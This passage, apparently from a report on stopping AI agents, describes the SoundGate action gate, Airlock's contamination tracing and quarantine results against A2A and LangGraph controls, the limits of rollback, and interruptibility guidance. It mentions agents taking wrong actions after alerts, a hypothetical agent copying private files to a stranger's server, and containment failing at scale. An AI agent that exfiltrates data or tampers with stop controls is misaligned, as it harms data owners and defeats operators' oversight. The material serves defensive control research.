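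A tool that can contact only SoundGate can't contact the mail server, so a real deployment would presumably need another trusted program to send the released email. Khan's restricted tests didn't have this problem because their scripted tools needed no outside service. A coding agent is even harder to restrict because it constantly needs to change files. The operating system can confine its writes to one folder, but an unwrapped shell command can still overwrite the wrong file inside that folder.

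SoundGate also adds a point of failure. If a wrapper can't reach it, the wrapper refuses the action, so an outage blocks every protected tool. This is reasonable for payments, but it could be harmful for an agent that keeps a service running.

Khan designed the tests, measured the frameworks and built the repair, SoundGate. SoundGate enforces the same four clauses that Khan used to judge the frameworks, so it isn't surprising that it passes. Khan answers that the difficult part is enforcing them through crashes and simultaneous requests, and the two faults found during verification support this. Other people can repeat the tests using the published code. An independent team's trial on a large existing agent would better show how many effects developers fail to route through the gate.

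### Stopping only the affected work

When many agents work together and only one has gone wrong, stopping all of them also halts the others' useful work. Stopping only the faulty agent may not be enough, because others may already have used its output. Airlock, the system built by Zhan and colleagues, records which agents read which data and uses that record to determine what to stop.

When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces it forward. It treats a task as contaminated if it used the faulty output or used data from a task that was already contaminated. Airlock can then respond in two ways. "Full quarantine" pauses every contaminated task and blocks its actions. The "optimized cut" looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the contaminated tasks from the actions the operator wants to protect.

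A restriction is useful only if it arrives in time. By default, Airlock allows 400 milliseconds for a command to reach a site and another 50 for planning, so it doesn't rely on a restriction to block an action that could happen in 300 milliseconds. It may rely on one for an action two seconds away. The optimized cut first applies its restrictions, adding broader temporary holds where those may not arrive in time. It lifts any unneeded holds only after every site involved has confirmed the restrictions and sent its records up to that point.

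#### How Airlock compared with ordinary controls

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock, the A2A protocol's software and LangGraph on the same workflows and faults. The table covers runs in which an agent produced faulty content. A run was clean if no contaminated action occurred at a protected destination after the alert. "Work kept" is the median share of healthy work at risk that finished without being redone.

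| Control | Clean runs | Work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The ordinary controls either missed agents that had already read the bad data or discarded most of the healthy work. Airlock avoided both problems. Its two methods, full quarantine and the optimized cut, did not differ significantly in these workflows, and full quarantine needed fewer control messages. The optimized cut had a clear advantage only when the fault spread very widely. In ten paired runs of that case, it kept 100 percent of the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54 percent.

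Zhan and colleagues also tested Airlock in 161 runs with language models that controlled real lamps and posted room announcements. The models carried out dozens of wrong actions after the alert when there was no containment, and none with either Airlock method. The optimized cut also let an assistant keep answering questions, and it answered five of six correctly in each run where the fault began with the main planner.

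A contaminated agent that keeps running can also give wrong answers. In a separate smart-home service, the optimized cut blocked the lamp commands but let the assistant keep replying, because the operator had not classed replies as protected. When the alert came late, the assistant gave an average of about 33 contaminated answers per run and no correct ones. Full quarantine prevented those answers by stopping the assistant entirely. An operator who wants to prevent wrong information as well as wrong actions has to class replies as protected or accept losing the assistant.

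In the main comparisons, Airlock received a correct alert identifying the source of the fault, so the results measure containment, not detection. Seven contaminated lamp commands had typically run in the smart-home service before the late alert. Airlock also relies on all data and actions passing through its records, as SoundGate relies on all effects passing through its gate.

In the current version of Airlock, the central coordinator starts to fall behind beyond about ten agents on three machines. In a stress test with 63 agents, its records lagged by as much as 90 seconds, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean after the alert. But Airlock never reported those incidents as contained, so an operator would not have been told falsely that the agents had stopped.

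### What a stop cannot undo

Operators often want to reverse the agent's changes as well as stop it. The usual method is rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. Rollback works well for a database change that isn't final yet, because the database can discard the whole change. It is less reliable for anything that other people or systems have already used.

| What the agent did | What can reverse it | What may remain |
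|---|---|---|
| Deleted a local file | Restoring a backup | Loss of any changes made since the backup |
| Made a payment | A refund | Fees, delays or a refused refund |
| Sent an email | A correction | The recipient has the original |
| Started a job on someone else's server | A request to cancel it | The job may continue |

Rolling back an agent doesn't undo its external actions. LangGraph can return a workflow to a checkpoint from before a fault and run it again. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, this reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. A harness that rolls back after a stop should therefore restore the saved state and wait for instructions before rerunning any work.

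Some systems offset an action with a second one, such as cancelling a hotel booking they made. Khan describes Atomix, a system that delays some effects until it is safe to commit them and offsets others if the work fails. Khan points out that many of the actions people most want to control, including emails and payments, may not be truly reversible. A short delay before sending is more useful in those cases. If an email tool waits thirty seconds, a person can still stop the message, but every email goes out thirty seconds late.

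A delay doesn't help once the work has moved to a machine the operator doesn't control. Lu notes that a shutdown can end only activity still under the operator's control and can't necessarily reverse a change to another organisation's system or retrieve information already sent outside. If an agent has copied private files to a stranger's server, the operator can revoke the agent's access and ask the server's owner to delete the files, but these steps are separate from pressing stop.

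### Official guidance on interruptibility

Guidance for people who build and run agents includes a principle called interruptibility, under which people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the controls. Developers should put these controls outside the model's reasoning. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

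Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority applied the same idea to OpenClaw and recommended running kill switches separately from the agent. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The principle is sound, but software can't "reverse" a sent email or a leaked file. The principle also doesn't specify when the screen may show "stopped", so the survivor check in step 7 is still needed.

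The guidance also recommends milder options than a full stop, such as slowing an agent's tool calls, pausing it or cutting off its access to sensitive systems. These make a false alarm less disruptive, because the operator can investigate a suspicious action without losing hours of work. A pause in the middle of a database change can do harm, though, so someone has to decide fairly soon whether to resume the work or end it.
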